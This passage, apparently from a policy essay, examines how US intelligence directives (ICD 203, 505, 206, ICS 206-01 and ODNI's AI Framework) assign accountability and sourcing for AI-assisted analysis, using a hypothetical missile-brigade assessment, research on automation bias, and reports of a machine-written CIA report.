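The Framework also relies on ICD 203 here, but misquotes it. Its official web text quotes the directive as requiring awareness of "assumptions and risks". ODNI's published version of the directive has "assumptions and reasoning", and the notes on later amendments list no change to that phrase. The error has no legal effect, but it omits the more demanding half of the duty. An agency can assess a tool's risks when it buys the tool, but only the analyst can examine the reasoning that led from 40 reports to "probably". Someone who knew ICD 203 only from this quotation wouldn't learn that the directive requires this.

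### "How do you know this?"

The Framework's other reference to ICD 203, under transparency, says agencies should decide what level of explainability the AI's purpose requires and whether that level conforms with the directive. ICD 203 doesn't set a level, but a workable answer is that analysts must understand the tool well enough to meet the directive's standards on sourcing and argument.

AI can reach the expected result using what the Framework calls "inappropriate criteria". For example, a detector might learn to recognise the cleared snow around launchers in its training pictures instead of the launchers themselves. It would then do well in winter tests but fail in summer. The Framework favours explainable methods for this reason, but only "to the extent practicable".

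Other questions cover how agencies clearly mark outputs as coming from an AI, how the results were independently verified, and whether staff have documented that machine errors may differ from human ones. The marking question assumes that agencies do mark outputs, but leaves open whether the mark should stay when an analyst moves a sentence into a finished product.

A customer may also ask, "How do you know this?" Huebner said in 2020, according to C4ISRNET, that a briefer asked this by a cabinet member could never reply that "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us". A good answer about the brigade would cover the images and reports, the detector's record with this type of launcher, who checked the pictures by eye, and why an exercise is less likely. Asking the language model why it wrote "probably" would not be enough, because its explanation would be more generated text and may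 not describe how it arrived at the word.

Officials had simpler tools in mind in 2020. Dean Souleles, who ran ODNI's AI innovation hub, said that an algorithm could count aircraft on a runway but could not explain why there were fewer than the day before. A language model can now draft that kind of explanation. The Framework's questions still apply to it, but are harder to answer than for a program that counts aircraft.

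### Do the questions change anything?

There is a good case for asking questions instead of giving orders. Huebner told reporters that the Defense Department's AI principles covered one department, while ODNI's had to cover 17 agencies with different authorities and missions. A rule specific enough for speech transcription would be of little use to an office that tracks missiles. Souleles added that it was "too early to define a long list of do's and don'ts". The Framework avoids the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person takes part in each decision. According to FedScoop, Huebner described the aim as a "consistent approach to reasoned judgment".

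Written answers also leave a record. When reporters asked how ODNI would verify that agencies were following the texts, Huebner pointed to the documentation, which lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could then examine. If an agency records that analysts will open ten of every 40 reports before using a summary, an inspector can find out whether they did. But the Framework also accepts an answer like "a human reviews the output", which gives an inspector almost nothing to test.

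The framework sets no deadline for answering its questions and names nobody to review the answers. ICD 505 later required agencies to adhere to both the principles and the framework, but it is hard to say what adhering to a set of questions involves.

Many of the framework's questions are for builders, because they concern the goal of "creating this AI" or the parameters and weights that someone has chosen. In ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), then-Director John Ratcliffe said the principles and framework would help guide "our mission leads and data scientists". An analyst who receives a finished tool can't answer most of the questions about data and testing, and has to get the answers from whoever runs it.

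Outsiders noticed the gap once language models arrived. *IC Fact Sheet* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, urged the Director to set up a committee whose tasks would include writing tradecraft standards for generative AI in finished intelligence. In May 2024 the IC's AI chief was preparing new rules, but he said officials did not want to be "dictatorial" while they were still working much of it out (The Washington Times, 2024).

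The case for questions is strongest for a tool that one office runs and many people use, because its managers can answer once and share the answers. It is weaker for an analyst with a machine draft and an hour until the deadline, who mainly needs the questions about what to know about the tool and how to answer a sceptical customer. An agency could require short written answers to those two questions before a machine-drafted judgment goes to review, which would give it something close to the adoption test that ICD 203 lacks.

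### The 2024 guidance on foundation models

Huebner told reporters to expect further versions of the Framework as the technology matured. More than six years later, its official web text is still labelled Version 1.0, June 2020. The main later addition is a separate document, the Intelligence Community's (2024) interim guidance on foundation models. Foundation models, which include large language models, are AI systems trained on broad data and usable for many tasks.

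Government lawyers wrote the interim guidance to settle how existing rules on intelligence data, especially data about Americans, apply to AI models. The rules come from Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs intelligence activities, and from guidelines that the Attorney General approves for each agency. Under the guidance, an agency that acquires a model does not generally "collect" the data used to train it. If the agency then trains the model further on information its guidelines cover, or connects the model to such information, the usual limits on use, searching, retention and sharing apply. Every prompt must serve an authorised purpose, even one that an analyst types into a public chatbot.

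The part of the guidance on prompts matters most to an analyst. A model's summary of 40 reports that the agency already holds does not normally count as new collection. But suppose the analyst asks the model who supplied a brigade's trucks, and it names an American businessman who appears nowhere in the agency's files. If the analyst copies, saves or uses the name, then under the guidance the agency is presumed to have collected it, and the protections for US persons apply. The guidance includes no instruction to check whether the model made the name up.

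Agencies should also "explore mechanisms" for marking information about US persons that a model returns, and any product containing it, so that overseers can trace the information to the model. A sentence about foreign launchers would not need this mark. Like the human-centred principle, the guidance is most demanding where Americans' rights are at stake. It has no passage on human judgment and does not revise any of the Framework's questions.

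Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, finds the guidance largely sound but objects to its rules on further training. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights, so there is no separate record to find and delete, as there is in a database. Feldman expects cautious agencies to stop adapting models themselves and to buy commercial ones that they cannot inspect. That would make it harder for analysts to learn how reliable a tool is. This is a prediction about how agencies will read the rules, which the guidance applies only "where applicable". Feldman acknowledges that models sometimes memorise and reproduce passages from their training data, but argues that technical safeguards can increasingly manage the risk.

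The lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months. According to Feldman, the government had not publicly issued a revision as of July 2026. The guidance repeatedly refers agencies to a 2024 framework on AI in national security, which accompanied a Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced in June that a new memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25. The framework's status is unclear because the announcement does not mention it.

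### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers websites, reports and policy documents but not statutes, and that agencies have used both terms since. The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which ICD 505 also uses, so the term includes programs that find launchers in photographs.

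One Intelligence Community web page now lists the Principles, the Framework, the 2024 national security framework and the interim guidance under "Super Intelligence" or "SI" titles, while another lists all four under their old names. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order does not require agencies to change documents already issued and sets no date for the switch, so the mixed titles break no rule.

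The evidence points to a change of name only. The legal definition has not changed, and the Framework's full text remains online under its old title and version number, though matching titles can't prove that every sentence beneath them is the same. Section 3334m and ICD 505 still apply to the renamed texts, since both also cover successors.

The name could still affect what the guidance covers. The order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said Congress will reserve the term for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. If Congress wrote that narrower meaning into law, the retitled guidance might no longer clearly cover the launcher detector.

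The new label may also lead analysts to defer to a tool more than its test results justify, for example when they see launchers labeled as detected by "Super Intelligence". This is only a guess, but an agency could reasonably consider it when answering the Framework's question about human bias.

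## Who answers for a machine-assisted product

An analyst who trusts the launcher detector too readily still has to answer for the resulting assessment. Under ODNI's ICD 505, IC personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive with the help of AI. The word "remain" suggests the directive preserves an existing duty. An agency can't respond to a complaint about the brigade assessment by blaming the language model.

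However, the directive does not define "responsible" or "accountable", and "personnel" could mean the analyst, the supervisor who approved the draft or the manager who bought the tool.

### Four meanings of responsibility

People use "responsible" for at least four different things, which usually go together when one person does all the work. They come apart in the brigade case:

- **Doing the task.** The detector found the launchers. The language model read the 40 reports and wrote the sentence.
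- **Holding the assigned role.** The agency gave the analyst the job of assessing the brigade and the supervisor the job of reviewing the draft. They hold those roles even if a machine does most of the work.
- **Being answerable for an error.** If the brigade was only on exercise, someone has to explain the mistake, correct the product and warn its readers.
- **Deserving blame.** This depends on what a person knew, what they could have done and whether they took reasonable care.

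ICD 505 assigns answerability most clearly. It doesn't require people to do the task themselves, since one of its stated aims is to "accelerate and increase" the adoption of AI. It creates some roles, mainly for officials who oversee AI, but leaves agencies to decide who writes and reviews a product. It sets no standard of care and no penalties, and it doesn't list what would excuse someone from blame.

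Individual staff must also understand the appropriate use of each AI system they deal with, and they are accountable for keeping to it. If an agency has approved a summarising tool only for deciding which reports to read first, an analyst who uses it to draft key judgments breaks this rule, even when the judgments turn out to be right.

The word "outcomes" is harder to interpret. If a commander strikes the garrison because of the assessment, the strike is in some sense an outcome of the analysis. But the commander usually isn't IC personnel, and military law has its own doctrine of command responsibility. The sensible reading is that the analyst answers for the assessment and not for the strike, but the directive doesn't make that distinction.

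A companion provision requires that staff be able to review and challenge AI findings, and to reject or replace them "when appropriate". It doesn't oblige them to do so. An agency would breach the provision by building a system that put the model's sentence straight into a finished product with no way to stop it. An analyst who could have opened the 40 reports but didn't would not breach it, though they might well breach ICD 203. The directive never connects the two provisions, so it doesn't make accountability depend on whether the person could actually reject the finding.

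### Which tools the directive covers

ICD 505 exempts AI that is free to the public from everything except its provisions on a shared framework for managing AI risk, as long as the agency uses the AI on the same terms as everyone else, hasn't modified it and obeys other laws and policies. The exemption doesn't cover paid subscriptions. It also doesn't cover a public model that an agency hosts on a classified network, because the public can't use it on those terms.

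If an analyst asks a free chatbot how missile brigades usually deploy and pastes the answer into an assessment, ICD 505's sentence on accountability does not cover that answer. This changes little for the analyst, because ICD 203 still governs the product. The agency is affected more, because ICD 505 does not require it to audit the chatbot or collect complaints about it, even though the agency probably knows less about that chatbot than about any tool it runs itself.

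There are two narrower exemptions. Agencies can test a product before deciding whether to buy it, provided they don't otherwise use it in operations. Intelligence organisations within a larger department can use that department's AI for non-intelligence purposes, as long as it isn't hosted on IC networks. A Pentagon chatbot that answers DIA employees' questions about leave would qualify.

### What agencies have to build

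The Director must designate a Chief AI Officer for the whole IC, who is the "accountable official" for carrying out the directive. The agencies' own Chief AI Officers should be senior officials with the authority to speak for their agencies on AI and enough insight into the tools to apply the rules. They form a council under the IC's Chief AI Officer. The IC-wide post is very important because its holder must set up the model registry, write the risk framework and issue much of the other guidance, but it may be vacant.

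The agencies' duties are easiest to understand after something has gone wrong. Suppose the launchers return to the garrison within a week, and the analyst discovers the six exercise reports that the language model left out.

The agency should already have told the analyst how to give feedback on the tool's performance. It must respond when a tool does not perform as expected, and fix the problem where needed. Separate channels exist for reporting misuse, unintended bias and threats to privacy or civil liberties, and they allow anonymous complaints "when appropriate".

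Each agency must also have processes for identifying who is accountable for unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased outputs. This is the closest the directive comes to naming a responsible person, but it leaves the choice to the agencies. One agency could comply by making the product's author answer for an omission by default, and another by starting with the office that runs the tool.

The directive requires agencies to be able to audit each AI system, including its hardware, software and data, and to do so periodically. Their staff must be able to review and verify the results. In the brigade case, an auditor could run the same 40 reports through the same version of the model to see whether it drops the exercise reports again. That would help to distinguish a flaw in the tool from a careless prompt. The directive sets no interval between audits and doesn't require the auditor to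 be independent of the office that bought the tool.

The model registry is a central inventory of the IC's AI models that staff across the community should be able to search. Once the Chief AI Officer designates the registry, each agency must document and register every model. An analyst at another agency could then learn that they rely on the model that missed the exercise reports. The Chief AI Officer decides what an entry contains, but the directive doesn't require entries to list known failures.

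Other agencies might not otherwise hear about the flaw. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, but discovering an old flaw isn't a change. Other agencies are more likely to hear if a contractor built the model, because the directive calls for procedures to share information about contractors' systems that prove unsafe, insecure or untrustworthy. Those procedures would probably cover a commercial model that leaves out contrary evidence.

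Agencies make some decisions that affect the analyst long before drafting begins. Each agency must approve a tool for its intended use and keep testing it for unexpected shifts in performance. It may waive minimum risk practices if it reports the waiver within three days to the IC's Chief AI Officer, who then makes the waiver available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. Nobody has to tell the analyst, who may end up answering for the output of a tool without knowing that the agency had exempted it from a safeguard.

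The minimum practices themselves are now uncertain, because ICD 505 takes them from the replaced NSM-25 memorandum and the 2024 framework that accompanied it.

### Is it fair to hold the analyst accountable?

The main objection to all this is that an agency can make a person accountable on paper without giving them any real control. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold someone accountable for an error only if they could have detected it and refused the output.
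2. The speed, volume and opacity of AI can remove that ability.
3. ICD 505 holds personnel accountable whether or not they had it.
4. So in some cases the accountability is only nominal, and may be unfair.

The opening premise is right about blame but too strong for answerability. A newspaper editor prints corrections even for errors that no reasonable editor would have caught, because readers need to know who will correct the record. If ICD 505 assigns only answerability, an analyst can owe an explanation for the brigade assessment without deserving a reprimand.

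That defence depends on agencies keeping the two apart, which may be difficult. A manager deciding on promotions may remember that an analyst signed three wrong assessments and forget that a faulty tool contributed to all of them. An agency's process for identifying accountability could prevent this if it recorded what the analyst could check, but the directive doesn't require such a record.

The premise about lost ability is true as stated, because AI plainly *can* outrun a reader. How often it does so depends on the task. Suppose each of the 40 reports takes five minutes to read and the analyst has an hour. Reading all of them would take more than three hours, but the analyst could open ten. If they choose those ten at random, the chance of missing all six exercise reports is the number of ways to pick six reports from the 30 unopened ones, divided by the number of ways to pick six from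 all 40:

C(30, 6) / C(40, 6) = 593,775 / 3,838,380 ≈ 0.15

A spot check of ten reports would therefore turn up at least one of the six exercise reports among the 40 about 85% of the time. If only one of the 40 were an exercise report, the chance would fall to 25%. With six among 4,000, it would be only about 1.5%. A large volume of reports makes a spot check unreliable mainly when the contrary evidence is rare, and a report from one well-placed source who contradicts everyone else is what an analyst would least like to miss. A keyword search for "exercise" would help only if the analyst had already thought of that explanation.

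Opacity matters less in this example because the analyst can compare the model's summary with the reports without knowing how the model works. It would matter much more if a model inferred the deployment from patterns in millions of phone records. The analyst could not check that inference by reading a few documents, and would have little to go on except the tool's past performance.

### What machine assistance does to the reviewer

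The calculation assumes that the analyst decides to check. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) doubts that this will always happen. Pfaff, who teaches research at the National Intelligence University, argues that generative AI is the first "cognitive technology" the IC has adopted, because it helps form hypotheses and frame problems as well as supplying data. The analyst's role becomes judging the machine's reasoning, and a busy analyst may accept it uncritically.

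This strengthens the objection, because an analyst with the time and authority to reject the model's answer may still never consider that the brigade is on an exercise if the model has already framed the question as whether it has deployed. Pfaff also fears that junior analysts will lose some of the back-and-forth with mentors through which they learn to judge evidence. She offers no experiment of her own, and one of her supporting points is weak. She reports that a language model will answer no if asked whether it can generate new knowledge, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. Her argument doesn't need this point, since an analyst can defer too much to a capable machine as easily as to a poor one.

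In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson raises a related concern from the Office of Naval Intelligence. He argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, an audit that counts wrong outputs could miss the effect. Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* warns that regular use of generative AI may erode the national security workforce's cognitive skills. If that happens, people would still have the formal power to reject a finding, but fewer could use it well.

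There is also experimental evidence about how people review machine advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output with too little checking. It leads people to miss problems the machine failed to flag and to follow the machine's advice against better evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the research, which Pfaff cites, found the bias in both experts and novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

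Horowitz and Kahn tested the effect in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to trained analysts. If it does, ICD 505's requirement that the workforce acquire "foundational" AI skills could leave some analysts with just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

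*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about reviewing a long draft from a current model.

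Given that last pattern, the power to reject a machine's output may not always make a product safer. If the detector recognises launchers better than the analyst does, the analyst's corrections may make the assessment worse. The case for human review is then strongest where the analyst has information that the machine lacks, such as the fact that this brigade holds an exercise every autumn.

### Supervisors, delegation and incentives

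Defenders of the rule can reply that intelligence agencies have always held people accountable for work they could not redo. The senior reviewer who approves the brigade assessment does not read the 40 reports, and a director who briefs the president reads even fewer. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as work in which decision-makers delegate "their senses and sense-making", because a military planner can't personally observe an enemy's missiles. On this view, handing some of the reading to a model adds one more step to a long chain of delegation.

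An analyst who signs a language model's draft is only partly like a supervisor who signs an analyst's work. The supervisor relies on the analyst's training and record, and can ask the analyst to explain a judgment. The analyst also has a reputation to lose and must answer for the work. A language model has no career at stake and can't reliably explain its own draft. An agency can partly make up for these gaps by testing the model on the particular task. Without test results, the analyst knows as little about the model's reliability as a supervisor would about a stranger's.

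ICD 505 gives this reply some support. It requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and the sourcing rules, and it requires them to ensure that people can reject the AI's findings. So if an agency gives analysts a tool that nobody can check in the time available, the agency has arguably broken the directive before any analyst has made a mistake. The official who approved the tool for that use should then have to answer first. The directive doesn't state this conclusion, however, and an analyst might find it hard to argue after an embarrassing error.

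The other common reply is that people who expect to explain a decision have an incentive to check it, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions. The setting was far from intelligence analysis, but the finding suggests that accountability can change how carefully people check a machine.

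The study supports a stricter rule than the one in ICD 505. Its participants knew that they personally would have to account for specific results, while ICD 505 refers to "IC personnel," a group of thousands. Agencies would close this gap if they named a person when answering the Framework's question about whether the accountable human knows they hold that role. But a strict rule wouldn't create more time, so an analyst with ten minutes and 4,000 reports would worry more without finding much more.

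Despite this objection, people can still be made to answer for machine-assisted work, but they should not be blamed for errors they had no fair chance to catch. Agencies have to show that people had that chance.

### The CIA's machine-written report

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Public accounts differ on how involved people were in producing the report.

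GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported only that AI "was recently used to generate an intelligence report". Its line about keeping humans "looped into the process" concerns the AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to put in its analytic software, so it isn't evidence that anyone reviewed the report. Defense One's shorter version of the article, published under the same title, omits the line.

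Politico used a stronger word, reporting in an article reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) that the CIA had created its "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". The phrase is the reporter's, not Ellis's. Other outlets strengthened the claim as they repeated it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written "without human involvement", again without quoting Ellis saying so.

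None of these accounts establishes that the CIA issued a report nobody had read. "Autonomous" could mean that a model chose the material and wrote the text before an officer approved it, or that no person took part at any stage. The accounts don't show which, and don't identify the report's subject or readers.

The report may not have been an analytic product. *The Silent Revolution* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026), an attendee's account, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. If that is correct, the model may have written up raw reporting, and ICD 203 would not apply to it. Politico's article is mainly about analysis, which suggests that the report was an analytic product. Only the attendee's account names the directorate, and its tone is too enthusiastic for it to settle the matter alone.

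ICD 505 would apply in either case, assuming the CIA didn't use a free public chatbot. If an officer reviewed and released the report, that officer is the obvious person to answer for it. If nobody did, the accountability sentence still rules out holding the machine responsible, but it doesn't identify who is. The candidates would include whoever started the task, whoever approved the tool for it and whoever controlled distribution.

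The directive's text requires only that staff be able to review and reject the findings of a machine-written report, not that a person review the report before it goes out. The risk framework could still restrict particular uses of AI.

### AI coworkers and "the thinking"

According to GovExec, Ellis also promised that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to examine. Simple News Channel also lists testing conclusions among the tasks, and quotes Ellis as wanting to ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions".

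Drafting a key judgment is hard to separate from thinking, because the draft has to contain some conclusion. "Help draft" can describe an analyst who has already decided what to conclude and asks the software for a clear sentence, or one who starts from the software's conclusion and looks for reasons to object. The promise makes sense in the first case, but much less in the second.

Using the same software to draft a judgment and check it against the standards creates another problem. If a model drafts the brigade judgment from an incomplete summary and then checks the draft for contrary evidence, it may find nothing missing because it was never given the exercise reports. A check that starts again from the original reports would be more useful.

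Ellis expects the coworkers within about two years. Within a decade, according to GovExec, he expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers managing teams of AI agents. Legal Tech Monitor describes this as a move from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop", which usually means that a person oversees the work and can intervene but doesn't take part in each step. An officer with ten agents would be in the position of a supervisor with ten subordinates, but might have to answer for far more text than any supervisor now signs. The argument that supervisors already sign work they can't redo would then matter much more, and agencies would need better records of what each agent had done.

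CIA Director John Ratcliffe defended moving quickly in a June speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). He said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" because no approach is risk-free. He reported nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, though some may not involve AI. He also said that good intelligence will always require good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

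Correcting course works when someone notices an error before a reader acts on it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The report was false, and sources told the reporters that AI had been used in it. A named official could have explained and withdrawn such a report afterwards, but that would have helped little if forces had already boarded or attacked the ship.

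Pfaff recommends audit logs, validation steps and reviews after a machine-derived judgment leads to a mistake. An agency could add a short record, made before release, of who adopted the judgment, what they opened, how long they had, and which official approved the tool for that kind of work. If the brigade assessment later proved wrong, the agency could tell whether the analyst had skipped a check or had never had time to make one.

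## How an AI system's contribution is sourced

A customer has to decide how far to trust the assessment while reading it, and the product's citations matter more for that decision than a record of who adopted the brigade judgment. Such a record mostly helps investigators after something has gone wrong.

Under ICD 203's first tradecraft standard, a product should identify the "underlying sources and methodologies" behind its judgments and describe what affects each source's quality and credibility. ODNI's factors include accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception, and the source's access, motivation and expertise. Some of these apply easily to an AI system. For example, a detector trained on old pictures may miss a new type of launcher, and a language model's training text stops at some date. Motivation is harder to apply, because a model has no grudge or need for money that an experienced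 officer could look for.

### The four mechanisms of ICD 206

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the detailed rules for "covered" products. Agencies designate these in consultation with ODNI from the types that rest mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. A covered product must also come from an agency's analytic arm, pass that agency's review and go to customers outside it. The model's summary of 40 reports therefore needs no citations while it stays with the analyst. A later directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), requires "all analytic products" to use proper sourcing in accordance with ICD 206. This seems to extend the rules to every product, although "in accordance with" may bring in ICD 206's limits.

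| Mechanism | What it contains | When a covered product needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote that identifies one source | Whenever the text names a source, or a judgment, alternative or confidence level depends on one |
| Appended reference citation | A separate entry for background or further reading | Never; it is optional |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what affects one source's quality or credibility | With each endnote citation, preferably in the main text and otherwise in the endnote |
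| Source summary statement | An assessment of the sources taken together | ODNI "strongly" encourages it, especially when the sources are many or complex |

An endnote gives the source's originator, a unique identifier, title, date and any page number. It also gives the classification of the endnote, of the information taken from the source and of the whole document.

Each endnote should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a form fit for analysis. If a model's summary mentions launchers north of the garrison because an informant saw them, the endnote should cite the informant's report, not the summary. The descriptor of an intelligence source must also come from the source document, and an analyst who changes it substantially must flag the change and give a reason. Machine summaries make this rule easy to break by accident. A report may describe its informant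 as having only indirect access and no record of earlier reporting, and the model may shorten this to "a source", which leaves an analyst who works from the summary alone with no descriptor to use.

The agency must keep a record of a source for at least a year if the source is likely to change or disappear, or is stored outside the agency's regular storage. ODNI's examples include a "chat session transcript". In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but the rule also fits a session with a language model, since the same prompt may produce a different answer after the model is updated.

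In a crisis, an agency may issue a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the citations within 30 days. This works for ordinary reports, which will still be in the database a month later. It is riskier for a model's output, which may be impossible to cite later if nobody saved the prompt and answer at the time.

### The AI fields in ICS 206-01

ICD 206 requires agencies to alert ODNI to new kinds of source that don't fit the directive's endnotes, so that ODNI can consider a standard for them. ICS 206-01 is such a standard. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence tradecraft, the standard's 2017 version did not mention AI. The December 2024 version has citation rules for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI.

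Zubic's *ICS 206–01* gives a checklist for AI tools that includes the tool's name, its version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it detects. Pangea Research also stresses the confidence threshold for computer vision, and the prompt and any system-level instructions for generative AI. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, an article for the data vendor Babel Street, quotes the standard's example for generative AI, which names the platform and gives the full prompt.

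These commentaries show what kind of detail an analyst should give the reader, but they are weaker evidence of which fields are required for each kind of AI. The table fills in the fields they list for three tools, using invented entries.

| Field | Machine learning: a program that ranks reports by relevance | Computer vision: the launcher detector | Generative AI: the summarising model |
|---|---|---|---|
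| Name and version | Product and release number | Product and release number | Model, release number and platform |
| Parameters | Score below which it hides a report | Score above which it marks an object | System-level instructions |
| Training data | Old reports that analysts marked as relevant | Labelled satellite images, with sensor and season | Whatever the vendor discloses |
| Performance | Precision and recall on reports it has not seen | Precision and recall for this launcher type | Results of a test on the same kind of summary |
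| Prompt | None | None | Full text |

The fields suit the detector better than the language model. Evaluators can count how many launchers a detector found and missed, but they cannot score a summary this way until an agency decides what a good one must contain. The agency could, for instance, measure how often summaries mention evidence against their own conclusions.

The standard's example for generative AI also shows that a citation can look complete while conveying little. The prompt is a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history, with citations from *National Geographic*. A source descriptor is supposed to cover the factors that affect a source's quality or credibility, but the example, as Mason quotes it, covers none of them. A reader learns what someone typed into a tool, but not whether the *National Geographic* articles exist or whether anyone opened them. If the articles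 exist, they are the more original source, and the analyst should cite them directly. One extra sentence would help a lot, such as "The analyst found four of the five articles and removed the claim that relied on the fifth."

Officials intended citations to cover more than the prompt, which is only a small part of how a model arrives at a judgment. Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts could now cite a machine's inferences, judgments and scores, and also "cite how they were determined". His colleague Jason Barrett called the standard the first of several updates.

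### AI that reads classified reports

Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that ICS 206-01 applies to open-source reporting and to all-source analysis across the IC. MeriTalk also lists all-source products among those the standard covers. So even a highly classified assessment has to follow the standard when it cites a public web page or a commercial satellite image.

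That settles which products the standard covers, but not which AI systems. Its title limits it to publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, and ODNI (2025) announced its release as a standard for the open-source discipline. On the natural reading, the AI fields apply when the detector examines a commercial satellite picture or an AI system summarizes 40 news articles. They probably don't apply when the picture comes from a spy satellite or the summary is of 40 secret reports.

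Treating a licensed language model's output as commercially available information would stretch the standard's definition, because the company supplied the model but the information came from the secret reports. An agency could still argue for this wider reading, since the definition, as quoted by Pangea Research, includes information that companies provide exclusively to the government at its request. ODNI could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification.

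Under the narrow reading, the citation standard covers a free public chatbot, but most of the AI directive, ICD 505, does not. ICD 505 does cover a language model that an agency runs on secret reports, but the AI citation fields probably don't, even though that model is much more likely to shape a key judgment. An agency is still free to use the fields for it. Agency heads arguably also have a duty to raise the problem, since ICD 206 requires them to report new sources that its endnotes don't fit.

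Source descriptors are a practical obstacle. Analysts may write their own for most public sources, but for intelligence sources they have to draw on the source document, and a model's output doesn't include a paragraph on its own reliability. The office that runs the tool could publish one, with test results for each approved use, for analysts to copy from.

### Source, method or writer

Pangea Research reads ICS 206-01 as treating AI tools as sources. On this view, training data corresponds to an informant's access and an accuracy rate to the informant's record. ICD 206's definition of a source is broad enough for this reading, since it includes any originator or parcel of data that "contributes to, affects, or is used to evaluate" the basis for analysis.

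An AI system could equally be called a source, a method or a writer, because ICD 203 mentions methodologies as well as sources, and a language model drafts sentences. The label affects what the reader receives. If the system is a source, the reader gets an endnote and a descriptor. If it is a method, the reader gets an explanation somewhere in the product. If it is a writer, the reader gets nothing, because ICD 206 has no field for who drafted a sentence. ICD 505's rules on notices separately cover whether to tell readers that a machine did the drafting.

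For the launchers that the detector found, "method" best describes the detector's role if an imagery specialist has looked at the image. The image is then the source, and a reader with access can open it and see the launchers. If nobody has looked, the analyst is relying on the detector's record of what it marked. That record is itself a source, and the analyst needs to state in its descriptor that no person has confirmed it. "Writer" doesn't fit because the detector wrote nothing.

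The summary of 40 reports is harder to source. Calling the model a source conflicts with the rule about the most original source, because the original sources are the reports. Calling it a writer sends the reader to the right documents but hides that the model selected what to leave out. If the analyst then cites the reports in endnotes without having read them, the reader will assume that the analyst did. "Method" is the best of the three labels, as long as the explanation covers how the model selected material and how much of it the analyst checked.

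Suppose the draft also contains the sentence "Brigades of this type usually leave their garrisons for three weeks each autumn", and none of the 40 reports supports it. The model has produced it from patterns in its training text. An endnote could name the model as the source, but it would give readers no evidence to check. Repeating the prompt might give a different number of weeks, and even the same number would show only that the model is consistent. Describing the model as a method doesn't help either, because the analyst can't identify the data it worked on. If the model is only the writer, the sentence is unsupported, and an editor would ask where it came from.

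The last response is the right one. The analyst should look for a document that supports the claim and cite it. If there isn't one, the analyst should delete the sentence or label it as an assumption. The claim isn't evidence just because a fluent program produced it, but it can still be a useful lead, especially here, where it points towards the exercise.

The right label for a model's contribution depends on whether its output rests on material a reader could check. If it does, the analyst should cite that material and describe the AI's role as a method. If the output is all the analyst examined, it needs its own endnote, and the descriptor should make that clear.

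### Citations for the brigade assessment

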